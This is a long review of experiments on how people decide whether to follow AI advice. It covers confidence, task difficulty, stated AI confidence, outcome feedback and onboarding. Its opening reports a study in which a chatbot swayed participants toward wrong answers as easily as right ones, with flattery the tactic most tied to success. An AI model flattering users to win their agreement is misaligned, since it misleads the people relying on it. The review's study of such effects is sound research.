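This was a hard test because participants couldn't judge the chatbot by how often it agreed with them. The first four questions were two that the participant had confidently answered correctly and two that she had confidently answered incorrectly, so a chatbot that was always right and one that was always wrong would each agree with her twice. She could go only by the quality of the arguments, which was not enough to tell whether the chatbot was right. In the first experiment, participants had been 91% confident in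 these answers on average, although only half of them were right. In everyday life, people who feel that sure are presumably right more often, so they would have a better chance of noticing a chatbot that was always wrong.

The conversation itself seems to add to the persuasion. Participants followed the chatbot much more often when they could talk to it than when they only saw its answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. (The first experiment used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025 that is no longer current.)

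### A person's own confidence

People accept advice more readily when they doubt their own answer. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, where participants did see outcomes, the odds that the chatbot would change someone's mind fell by about 11% for each additional ten points of initial confidence. Using confidence to decide whether to accept advice works well only if people tend to be right when they feel confident.

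Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld studied how people make this decision in an experiment with 440 participants, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Salvador (2026) reports in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* that participants had a short conversation with another person and decided how much money to give that person. They then predicted how much the other person had given. Next they saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI, which the researchers had set above or below each participant's prediction, and made a final prediction. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy well, 48% of those with low confidence moved toward the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly.

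Participants were also less confident after seeing the estimate, especially if they rejected it. So a person can keep her answer and still be less sure of it, which a switch fraction would not show. However, the experiment had no comparison group without advice, so confidence might have fallen anyway when people rated it a second time.

Advice can also make people more confident. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants could ask to see a plan by GPT-4, from which the researchers had removed a key step. Those who were less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI were more likely to ask. In a second study, with 300 people, the researchers chose at random who would see the AI's advice. Seeing it raised people's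 confidence in both the AI and themselves, even though they had no evidence that the plan was good. Participants who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but often did not check the advice thoroughly, so they left out important information.

The two results are compatible because Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had already committed to a number when the supposed AI contradicted it, while Colombatto and colleagues' participants could use the AI's plan before finishing their own.

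Confidence may be a particularly poor guide for people who already work with AI. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which AI users were highly confident both when their answers were right and when they were wrong. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* summarises research in which people made too little use of good advice, especially from the best advisers, even after learning how able they and the adviser were. They seemed to accept that the adviser knew more on average, but too often treated the case in front of them as an exception.

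### How hard the task is

Using more advice on hard questions makes sense. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked whether difficulty also changes whose advice people prefer. In three experiments, about 1,500 online workers in total estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds, saw advice and estimated again. Each worker saw five hard pictures and five easy ones, which were enlarged corners of hard pictures. The crowds ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. The advice was attributed either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true number, whichever source was named.

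In the first experiment, 530 participants each received advice from either an algorithm or a crowd. On easy pictures, the weight of advice was 0.11 higher for the algorithm than for the crowd, and on hard pictures the gap was about 0.04 wider. In the second experiment, 514 participants received advice from both. They relied on the two about equally on easy pictures and favored the algorithm only on hard ones. In all three experiments, the gap between the algorithm and the crowd was 0.036 to 0.038 larger on hard pictures than on easy ones.

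The effect of difficulty on the preference for the algorithm is consistent but small. In the first experiment, difficulty increased the weight participants gave to any advice by about 0.13, more than three times as much as it increased their preference for the algorithm. Earlier experiments had found that difficulty either reduced this preference or made no difference to it. Preferring the algorithm on hard pictures also seems reasonable, since people are bad at counting crowds of thousands and may expect a computer to do better. The advice in the first two experiments was always correct, so participants would have done best to adopt it completely.

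In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave bad advice less weight than good advice, by about 0.11 when it came from the crowd and 0.14 when it came from the algorithm, presumably because they could see that some of it was wrong. It is much easier to tell 20 people from 40 in a picture than 2,000 from 4,000. If the data were coded as Bogert and colleagues describe, the difference between good and bad advice shrank by 0.146 on hard pictures, which would remove it. People would then have relied on the advice most when they could not tell whether it was good.

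### The AI's stated confidence

Many systems show a confidence score with each prediction, and chatbots express confidence in words. Rechkemmer and Yin found in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that a model's confidence significantly affects what laypeople believe about its predictions. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that high confidence ratings can increase trust even when the AI does not give accurate information about the task.

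*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that people need an AI's confidence to have metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that it separates right answers from wrong ones. This differs from being well calibrated on average. Suppose two AIs are each right on 80 of 100 cases. The first reports 80% confidence every time, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user decide which answers to accept. The second reports 95% confidence on 60 cases, of which it gets 57 right, and about 58% on the other 40, of which it gets 23 right. A user who would be right 70% of the time on either group can follow the second AI on the first 60 cases and her own judgment on the other 40. She can expect 57 + 28 = 85 right answers, compared with 80 if she always followed either AI. The paper's behavioural experiment confirmed that people make better decisions when the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong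 ones.

Chatbots also give other signs of reliability, such as expressions of uncertainty and citations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which expressions of uncertainty changed how much people relied on language models. Access to sources may help people spot incorrect answers, especially if they open the sources, but citations can also increase trust when the sources give the answer little support.

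### When people rely on AI well

People sometimes use these cues well. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) reports an experiment in which 132 people identified objects such as bears and bicycles in distorted pictures. Each person classified 256 pictures, 192 of them with an AI classifier's help. The classifier's suggestions appeared with the picture, in a darker green when its confidence was higher. Different groups had a classifier that was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate.

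Participants did better with help from any of the three classifiers, even the one that was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy was close to an upper limit, which the researchers calculated as the share of pictures that either the person or the classifier would have got right. Even when participants had little confidence in their own answers, they did much better than they would have by always accepting the classifier's. The pictures they found difficult were often difficult for the classifier too, so following it whenever they were unsure would have been a poor strategy.

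Several features of the task made this easier. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, and they can check the suggestion "bear" by looking at the picture again, but nobody can check a prediction of re-arrest by rereading the file. The classifier sometimes highlighted several possible objects, so a person could find the right answer even when it wasn't the top guess. The upper limit did not account for this. Participants also saw the correct answer after every picture. The experiment is good evidence that people don't inevitably over-rely on AI, but we can't tell from it how well they would have done without feedback.

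### Expectations and thresholds

Two people can see the same cues and still rely on an AI to different degrees. Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021), in *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, separated two reasons for this. People differ in how well they expect the algorithm to perform, and in their threshold, which is how well they must expect it to perform before they will rely on it.

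The study included 103 online participants, who each played four investment games of 24 rounds. A human managed the fund in two of the games and an algorithm managed it in the other two, and returns were nearly identical. In each round, participants forecast the fund's return, decided whether to invest and then saw the result. The researchers defined a participant's threshold as the forecast at which that person was equally likely to invest or not.

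On average, participants invested about equally often with humans and algorithms, but individuals differed widely. Forty-five invested more often with humans, 46 with algorithms, and 12 showed no preference. Differences in expectations accounted for about 19% of the variation and differences in thresholds for about 47%. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.002), so people who expected little from algorithms were no more or less likely to set a higher threshold for them.

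The lack of correlation is more interesting than the percentages, which are less informative than they look. Fenneman and colleagues calculated the thresholds from the same investment decisions they were trying to explain, so a person who invests less often at a given forecast will almost by definition have a higher threshold.

People may reject a tool's advice because they underestimate its accuracy or because they require it to be much more accurate than they are. An experimenter who records only their decisions cannot tell which. Suppose that Nadia and Owen would each be right 65% of the time alone, and both reject advice from a tool that is right 80% of the time. Nadia would follow any tool that she expected to beat her own 65%, but she thinks this one is right only 60% of the time. Owen knows how accurate the tool is but will not follow a tool unless he expects it to be right at least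 85% of the time.

Telling people the tool's accuracy would solve Nadia's problem but not Owen's, because he already knows it. The right remedy for Owen depends on why his threshold is so high. If he believes he is right 85% of the time on his own, he needs to see his own results. If he fears being blamed for the tool's mistakes, his employer might have to change who is held responsible for them.

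The wrong remedy can also appear to work. Suppose Nadia's employer makes her more comfortable with the tool, so that her threshold falls from 65% to 55%. She starts accepting its advice, as she should, but she still thinks it is right only 60% of the time. If the employer later replaces it with a tool that is right 60% of the time, she will follow that one too, and do worse than she would alone.

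Experience with an algorithm may have opposing effects on reliance, lowering both the performance people require before they use it (their threshold) and the performance they expect from it. Fenneman and colleagues found that participants who started with an algorithm later invested with algorithms about seven percentage points more often than with humans, while those who started with a human invested with algorithms about three points less often. The difference came mainly from their thresholds, perhaps because people are more comfortable with whatever they meet first. But more experience with an imperfect algorithm also shows people more of its mistakes, which can lower their expectations. To find out whether someone avoids an algorithm because of low expectations or a high threshold, researchers can ask her how well she expects it to perform before she decides whether to use it, as Fenneman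 and colleagues did.

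## How seeing outcomes changes reliance

Someone who learns the right answer after each decision can count the AI's mistakes and her own, rather than having to judge the AI by how often it agrees with her or how confident it sounds. She should follow it more if its advantage over her turns out to be bigger than she expected, and less if it turns out to be smaller.

### How far outcomes should move someone

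Suppose a user expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, and holds this view as firmly as if she had already seen it get eight out of ten cases right. She then watches it get 10 out of 15 right. Adding the two together gives 18 right answers out of 25, so her estimate falls to 72%. In general, if she expects accuracy *m* with the weight of *n* past cases, and then sees *k* right answers in *N* new cases, her new estimate is

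(*nm* + *k*) ÷ (*n* + *N*)

The size of the drop depends heavily on how much weight her expectation has. If her expectation had the weight of 50 past cases, the same 15 outcomes would lower her estimate only to 77%.

Feedback also teaches her about her own accuracy. Suppose she expected to be right 75% of the time on her own, again with the weight of ten cases, and she gets eight of the 15 right. Her estimate of her own accuracy falls to 62%, and the lead she sees for the AI grows from five points to ten. She should therefore rely on the AI more, even though she trusts it less. A researcher who measured only her trust would conclude that feedback had made her less willing to use the AI.

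### How little 15 outcomes can show

A model that is right 66% of the time will not get exactly 66% of any 15 cases right. The standard error of the share it gets right is

√(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percentage points. About one person in five will see the model get eight or fewer cases right, which makes it look little better than a coin toss. Another one in five will see it get 12 or more right, which makes it look at least 80% accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasters and Fogliato and colleagues' re-arrest participants both saw 15 outcomes.

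It is even harder for people to judge whether the model is better than they are, because only disagreements show which is better. In the earlier example, Ruth was right on 60 of 100 cases and her model on 70, and they disagreed on 40. She can expect about six disagreements in 15 cases. With exactly six, there is a 40% chance that the model does no better on them than she does, even though it is more accurate in the long run.

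Users of very accurate systems face a different problem because they may see no mistakes. An AI that is right 98% of the time has about a three in four chance of making no mistakes in 15 cases, and one that is right 90% of the time has a one in five chance. A user who sees 15 correct answers can't tell which of the two she is using, and she has learned nothing about where it fails.

### Feedback compared with explanations

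Many researchers have expected people to accept AI predictions more readily if they can see what the predictions depend on. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, compared this kind of explanation with outcome feedback in two experiments, with 800 and 711 online participants. The participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date. They first judged 12 couples on their own, the first two for practice. They then went through the same couples again with an AI's prediction for each and could revise their estimates.

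Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the model, either in general or for that couple. After each revised estimate, half of the participants in each group learned the actual outcome.

Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, and three of those four estimates could be due to chance. Ahn and colleagues call the weight of advice "behavioral trust", but it measures reliance.

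The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so following it more helped them, but not by much. Participants who saw neither charts nor outcomes reduced their error by 14.6% when they revised their estimates. Those who saw outcomes but no charts reduced it by 18.5%, and those who saw outcomes and the general chart did best, reducing it by 22.1%. The effect of feedback on accuracy was statistically clear only in the first experiment, and the charts had no measurable effect in either.

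The benefit seems to have been small because feedback made people move further toward the AI in general, without making them much better at telling when they should. Among people who saw no charts, 57% of estimates improved on revision, with or without feedback. With feedback, error fell by more in the estimates that improved (43% instead of 31%), but it also rose by more in those that got worse (72% instead of 62%). People saw only 12 outcomes, which was hardly enough to work out which couples the AI misjudged.

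### When people can see which cases are hard

People can be much more selective about using an algorithm if they can see for themselves where they need help. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, showed students a cloud of moving dots and asked whether some of the dots were drifting left or right. Students were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and did little better than guessing on hard ones. An algorithm was right 70% of the time on both, and the students were told this. The best strategy was to use the algorithm on every hard display and ignore it on the easy ones.

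In the main experiment, 162 students judged six blocks of 80 displays, half of them hard. They could press a key and wait one second to see the algorithm's answer. Everyone had practised on easy displays and learned whether each answer was right, and half had also practised on hard ones. After each block of the test, half of the students saw their own accuracy on easy and hard displays.

The students asked for help mostly on the hard displays. Those who had practised on hard displays, and so had seen how badly they did alone, asked for help on 40% of them, while students without this practice asked on 30%. Both groups asked on only 8% of the easy displays, so the extra requests were on the displays where students needed more help.

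The summaries after each block made no overall difference. Among students who had practised only on easy displays, those who saw summaries asked for help less often (on 15% of all displays, compared with 24% for those who didn't see them). Liang and colleagues suggest that these students may have used the summaries to follow their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

Students still used the algorithm too little. They got 61% of the hard displays right, but could have got about 70% by always asking the algorithm and following its answer. In another experiment with 65 students, the researchers put the algorithm's score next to the student's own and told about half of them that using the algorithm on hard displays could get them to 70%. Those told this asked on 56% of the hard displays, compared with 47% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some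 students may have wanted to get better at the task themselves.

The results are encouraging about selective reliance, but the task made it unusually easy because anyone can see when a display is confusing. A person reading a defendant's file has no comparable sign that a case is hard, and may feel just as sure about the cases she gets wrong as about those she gets right.

### Totals and single cases

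Researchers can also add up the outcomes for people. Davis and Kottemann (1995), in *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task*, offered 157 people the recommendations of a simple decision rule while they planned production for a simulated business. Without further help, people underestimated how useful the rule was, and the rule vastly outperformed them. Some participants then received feedback that compared their results with what they would have achieved by using the rule. This substantially increased how useful they thought the rule was, how much they used it and how well they did.

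Davis and Kottemann also tried describing the benefits of the rule in advance. The description made people follow the rule more, but it improved performance only among those who received no feedback. The description partly substituted for feedback, so it could be useful where outcomes take years to arrive.

Feedback had the opposite effect in an experiment by Arkes and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues describe. Participants judged from three of a student's grades whether the student had made the honours roll. They had a rule that was right 70% of the time: answer "honours" if at least two of the grades are A's. The instructions warned one group that most people who try to beat the rule do a lot worse. Most participants tried anyway and scored lower than the rule. They departed from it more when they received feedback during the task than when they received none.

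The difference may be due to what the feedback let people compare. When people see their total next to what the rule would have achieved, they can tell how much worse they did by ignoring it, and the totals average out some of the luck. When they get feedback on individual cases, they see a 70% accurate rule fail about three times in ten, and each failure can suggest a new theory about when to override it. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and none of these experiments compared the two kinds of feedback on the same task.

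The summaries in Liang and colleagues' main experiment also gave totals but did not raise reliance. They showed only each student's own accuracy, so students had to compare it with the algorithm's 70% themselves.

### Reactions to machine errors and human errors

*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) cites two experiments in which bad advice reduced people's reliance on an algorithm more than their reliance on a human. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found that after a round of bad advice, people reduced the weight they gave to an algorithm much more sharply than the weight they gave to a human expert. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) found a similar difference in financial forecasting. If people updated only on accuracy and had expected the same of both advisers, the same mistake should have reduced their reliance on each about equally.

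It can be reasonable to react more strongly to a machine's error than to a human's. Suppose someone expects both advisers to be right 80% of the time, but has known many human experts and few algorithms. She is as sure of her estimate for the human as if she had seen ten cases, but for the machine, as if she had seen only four. One error from each would lower her estimate from 80% to 73% for the human and to 64% for the machine. She might also expect a program to repeat its mistake in the next similar case, whereas a person may learn from it. An experiment has to rule out these explanations to show that people are unfair to machines.

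Studies don't always find that errors reduce trust in an AI more than trust in a human. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, asked 294 South Korean adults with experience of investment funds to imagine three rounds of financial advice from either an AI or a human expert. In the second round, about two thirds of the participants read that the adviser's recommendation had lost money. Their trust fell sharply compared with that of participants whose adviser had been right. The abstract describes trust in AI as especially sensitive to errors, but changes in trust from round to round did not differ significantly between the AI and human advisers.

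Trust also recovered quickly. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the error and then read an explanation of it rated their trust at 4.50 in the first round and 4.75 in the third. Among those who saw the error but read no explanation, trust rose from 4.55 to 4.73. It also rose from 4.60 to 4.88 among people who never saw an error, so the general increase probably has little to do with repairing trust. Han and Ko report a stronger recovery after the second round among people who read an explanation, but the two groups were almost equal by the third. Questionnaire ratings of an imaginary adviser are weak evidence about whether people would follow the next recommendation when their own money was at stake.

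Ahn and colleagues measured reliance directly in their experiments. When following the AI had made people's answer worse, they gave its next prediction less weight, but only if they saw outcomes. This may have made them less accurate, because their errors on the next case also tended to be larger.

Knowing in advance that an AI will make mistakes may soften people's reaction to seeing them. Liang and colleagues looked at 73 students who had asked the algorithm about an easy display early on, when they could tell for themselves whether it was right. Some saw only mistakes, but the share of mistakes students saw had little to do with how often they later asked for help on hard displays. They already knew that the algorithm was wrong 30% of the time, so a few errors did not surprise them.

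Chong and colleagues (2022), whom Gill and colleagues also cite, found that inaccurate advice lowered people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. If both fall by the same amount, people have no reason to change how much they rely on the AI.

### Does the order of successes matter?

If an AI's accuracy is constant, how much people rely on it should depend only on the number of its past successes, not their order. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested this with 900 online participants and analysed 810 of them after excluding the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 histories of eight attempts, each marked as a success or failure, and decided after each history whether to count on the next attempt succeeding. Everyone saw the same histories, but one group read that they came from an AI model predicting share prices, another from a person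 predicting them, and a third from rolls of dice.

Participants counted on the next attempt much more often when a history contained mostly successes than when it contained mostly failures. The difference was 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the human and 30 for the dice. The small gap between the AI and the human was significant in only one of the two planned analyses.

To test the effect of order, Herold and colleagues compared histories with the same outcomes in reverse order, so that a run of successes came late in one and early in the other. For the dice, participants were 14 points less likely to count on a success if the successes were recent, as if the dice were due for a failure, which is the gambler's fallacy. For the AI and the human, order made almost no difference on average.

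The 56-point difference can't show whether participants overreacted to eight outcomes, because they could only answer yes or no. Someone who thought the chance of success was 49% after a poor history and 51% after a good one would sensibly always answer "no" after the poor history and "yes" after the good one.

Participants then learned how many of their guesses had been right and chose an AI or a human as the source of one last history. The researchers had selected real histories so that the most common guesses turned out mostly right for some participants and mostly wrong for others. Among those who had been judging the AI, 65% chose it again after mostly good results and 47% after mostly bad ones. Among those who had been judging humans, 25% chose a human again after mostly good results and 12% after mostly bad ones. The effect of good or bad results on choosing the same source again did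 not differ significantly between the AI and humans.

The finding about order applies to a source whose accuracy stays the same. If a developer keeps updating an AI, the AI's recent record is better evidence of its current accuracy than its early record, so users should give recent outcomes more weight.

### Errors on a different task

When an AI system does more than one job, people may judge it on one by what they have seen it do on another. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 611 online participants play farmers who predicted how much water two fictional crops needed, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. Participants received a useful tip about which numbers to look at for one crop but had to find the pattern themselves for the other.

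Participants studied 20 past rounds that showed the AI's prediction and the right answer for each crop, then made ten practice predictions with feedback. In the ten rounds that counted for payment, they saw no outcomes. They made their own predictions and decided for each crop whether to use the AI's instead.

For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, it was just as good on the easy crop but made large or frequent errors on the hard one. These errors led people to hand fewer of their easy-crop predictions to the AI in both versions of the experiment. In the first version, luck changed each crop's needs slightly in every round, and the AI's errors were large but came only about half the time. The share of easy-crop predictions handed to the AI fell from 46% to 35%. In the second, luck mattered in only about one round in five but could then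 matter a lot, and the AI's errors were moderate but constant. The share fell from 52% to 41%. Relying less on the AI made easy-crop predictions less accurate, because people's own predictions were off by about eight or nine points on average, compared with two or three for the AI's.

These participants had already seen 30 of the AI's predictions for the easy crop, alongside the right answers, so its record on the hard crop should have added very little to what they knew about its accuracy on the easy one. A person with no other information would be right to take the hard crop into account, because both tasks involve irrigation and the same three measurements.

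Errors on the easy crop had a less consistent effect on how often people delegated predictions for the hard crop. In one version of the experiment, the share delegated fell from 78% to 73%, which could be due to chance. In the other, it rose from 71% to 82%, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps an AI that does badly on one crop looks especially good on the other by comparison. Errors on one task can evidently change reliance on another, but we can't derive a simple rule for the direction from this experiment.

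### Learning over many rounds

People might do better with more practice. Gill and colleagues had students play rock-paper-scissors for money. In the main part of the experiment, 88 students each played 50 rounds with help from an algorithm that looked for patterns in their opponent's moves. The opponent was a student who had no such help. In each round, the students with the algorithm chose a move, saw its recommendation, and kept their move or switched. They then saw how both moves would have done.

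The algorithm beat about 60% of the participants when it played against them directly. But the students rejected its advice half the time when it contradicted their own choice, and on average they did no better than their unaided opponents. They did not become more accepting with experience, rejecting 34% of all recommendations in the first 25 rounds and 37% in the last 25. The half who rejected less advice beat their opponents on average, while the other half lost to theirs, and the gap between the two groups widened as the game went on.

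The students did react to results, as the table shows.

| What happened in the last round | Share who rejected the next recommendation |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice and won | 21% |
| Followed the advice and drew | 28% |
| Followed the advice and lost | 33% |
| Rejected the advice and won | 55% |
| Rejected the advice and drew | 56% |
| Rejected the advice and lost | just under 40% |

After rejecting advice, students seem to have treated a draw like a win. After following advice, however, they were more likely to reject the next recommendation if they had drawn than if they had won. Gill and colleagues conclude that people were stricter with the algorithm than with themselves. Students' early experience supports this, because those who saw the algorithm give more winning advice in the first few rounds rejected less of it later, while the success of their own first choices made no significant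 difference.

However, the students had little chance of learning that the advice was good. Always following it raised the chance of winning a round from about 31% to 35% and cut the chance of losing from 35% to 31%. With two points for a win and one for a draw, this adds about four and a half points over 50 rounds. Luck alone typically moves a player's score by nearly six points in either direction. A student who understood this would barely have changed her behaviour between rounds, and would have decided whether to follow the algorithm based mainly on what she knew about it beforehand.

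### Why feedback can push reliance either way

Seeing the same outcomes can lead one person to rely on an AI more and another to rely on it less. Suppose Priya and Tom each get 8 of 15 cases right and see the AI get 10 right. Beforehand, Priya expected the AI to be right 95% of the time and herself 70%, while Tom expected 60% for the AI and 75% for himself. Both gave these expectations as much weight as ten past cases.

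| | AI's expected lead before feedback | AI's expected lead after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | 95 − 70 = 25 points | 78 − 60 = 18 points |
| Tom | 60 − 75 = −15 points | 64 − 62 = 2 points |

Priya has reason to rely on the AI a little less, while Tom should start following it. Feedback would therefore lower reliance in an experiment with many people like Priya and raise it in one with many people like Tom.

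The result also depends on how accurate people are on their own. If Priya had got 13 of the 15 cases right, she would now estimate her own accuracy at 80% and the AI's at 78%. She should then prefer her own answers, and feedback would have lowered her reliance on the AI.

Like Tom, Davis and Kottemann's planners underrated a rule that performed much better than they did. Ahn and colleagues' AI was also better than most of the people it advised, and feedback raised reliance on it. In the re-arrest experiment, where the model was right only 66% of the time, feedback lowered reliance. Liang and colleagues' students knew the algorithm's accuracy from the start, so they could mainly use feedback to learn about their own performance.

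Sound updating can't explain every case in which people reject an AI's answers. Even after her disappointment, Priya expects the AI to beat her by 18 points, so she has no reason to choose her own answers over the AI's. Many forecasters in the first report of algorithm aversion did choose their own. Like the rock-paper-scissors players, they seem to have been stricter with the algorithm than with themselves. Showing people their own scores next to the AI's may help correct this, although it did not get Liang and colleagues' students to use the algorithm on every hard display. When an experiment introduces bonuses along with the feedback, some of the change in reliance may come from the money.

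## Training people before they use the AI

People who learn the outcome of every case soon get a rough idea of how often the AI is wrong, but they may need much longer to find out which cases it gets wrong. Onboarding is instruction or practice meant to teach them this directly, before they start using the AI in earnest.

Suppose Mira and Jonas each look for traffic lights in 100 photos, 50 taken by day and 50 at night, with an AI's help. The AI is right on 46 of the day photos and 30 of the night photos. Working alone, Mira and Jonas would each get 35 of the day photos and 35 of the night photos right. Both know that the AI is right 76% of the time and that they are right 70% of the time. Mira assumes that a computer sees better in the dark than she does, so she follows the AI at night and her own judgment by day, and gets 30 + 35 = 65 right. Jonas has learned that the AI is less accurate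 at night, so he does the opposite and gets 46 + 35 = 81 right. Jonas gets 16 more photos right than Mira, even though both know the AI's overall accuracy and follow it equally often.

Mira could eventually discover her mistake from ordinary outcomes. But in 15 photos, she would typically see the AI make three or four errors, about three of them at night. Those photos would also differ in weather, traffic and location, so she might just as easily attribute the errors to rain.

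### Practice on chosen cases

One solution is to choose practice cases that show where the AI fails. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) bases its method on a simple model of how people learn. A person starts with a habit, such as using the AI whenever she feels unsure. After practice, if a new case is similar enough to a practice case, she makes the choice that was right in that practice case. Otherwise, she follows her habit.

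An algorithm chooses the practice cases one at a time, each time adding the case that would prevent the most errors, given how far the person is likely to generalise from it. If people learned exactly as the algorithm assumes and never generalised too far, the chosen set would reduce errors by at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, as much as the best possible set. In a simulation with perfect learners, four practice images raised accuracy on an image task from 91% to 96%.

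Real people learned much less. The researchers recruited 150 online workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. A third of the workers practised on nine chosen questions. For each, they answered or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's. They also looked at two contrasting examples and wrote down a lesson, ideally something like "the AI is bad at soccer". They then answered 15 test questions without feedback, and could hand a question to the AI but couldn't see its answer first.

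A second group practised on examples chosen by LIME, an existing method for explaining a model's predictions. The third group did not practise but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 100, for how closely the final answers matched the correct ones.

| Group | All questions | Questions handed to the AI | Questions answered by the person |
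|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on chosen cases | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| Practice on LIME's examples | 52.9 | 48.1 | 56.9 |
| No practice, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

The people who practised on chosen cases did better on the questions they answered themselves, but worse than the group without practice on the questions they handed over to the AI. They scored 51% on the questions they handed over, barely better than the 47% or so expected from handing over questions at random, as the AI was right on seven of the 15 test questions. They also handed over slightly more questions than the group without practice (55% compared with 49%), so the training did not fix over-reliance.

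The comparison favoured the other group, who could see the AI's answers and reject the ones that looked wrong. But only 25 of the 50 people who practised on chosen cases wrote accurate lessons. Fourteen others wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Those with accurate lessons scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest, although people who write accurate lessons may also be better at answering questions. Those with accurate lessons often failed to follow them, even though the lessons stayed on the screen throughout the test. They scored only 53.4 on the questions they handed over to the AI, but would have scored close to 100 if they had followed their lessons perfectly.

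### Teaching rules in words

If half of the participants can't work out the lesson, it may be better to tell them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that automatically writes such lessons as natural-language rules.

The method starts by recording how people do the task alone and when they choose to use the AI. The algorithm then represents each case as a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together. It searches for clusters of cases where a rule, either to use the AI or to ignore it, would reduce errors the most compared with people's usual choices.

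Next, a language model describes the cluster in words. The algorithm searches for a case outside the cluster that fits the description and a case inside that doesn't, and the language model uses them to revise its description. In one example, a cluster contained photos of highways at night without cars. The first description didn't mention that the roads were empty. After two revisions, it was "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions."

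During onboarding, participants judged one case from each cluster and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read the rule, saw how accurate people and the AI were in that cluster, and could look through more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers tested this by having participants look for traffic lights in blurred road photos or answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Advice on the MMLU questions came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date. Each condition had about 50 participants, who judged 20 photos or answered 15 questions.

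| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no rules | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI after learning rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI after learning rules, with recommendations on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, with recommendations on screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

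People who learned the rules were more accurate on the photos than people who used the AI without them, and more accurate than the AI alone. They took about six seconds per photo instead of eight. They pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 26% of photos, compared with 17% for people who hadn't learned the rules, so the rules may have reduced under-reliance. But people could also see the AI's answer and enter it themselves, and the researchers did not report separate rates for following correct and incorrect advice.

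Another group practised on cases from a different algorithm's clusters, without reading any rules, and scored 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this was not significantly better than no onboarding, and take it as evidence that the benefit of their own method did not come from practice alone. This evidence is weak, because the two kinds of onboarding differ by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9.

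Showing the matching rule beside the AI's answer during the test did not help further. With the rule shown, people who had learned the rules used the AI's answer on 67% of photos, and their accuracy fell to about the AI's level. They may have treated the recommendations as a second piece of advice to accept.

Onboarding made no difference on the MMLU questions. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) suggest that participants already had enough information, because GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than they were and its one-sentence explanations often expressed uncertainty. All participants, including those who learned no rules, had also seen a card showing the AI's accuracy overall and on different kinds of cases.

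The card for the photos shows that a user must be able to recognise where the AI is less accurate before she knows the answer. It gave the AI's accuracy as 86% on photos with no traffic lights and 62% on photos with one to four, but a user who already knew how many traffic lights a photo contained would not need the AI. The figure for photos with no cars (83%) is easier to use, because she can usually see whether there are any cars.

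### Lessons about how AI fails

A more general approach is to teach people how machine learning works and why it makes mistakes. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied such lessons for people without technical training. These lessons don't require knowing where a particular model makes mistakes, which would be hard to determine for a chatbot that answers questions on almost anything.

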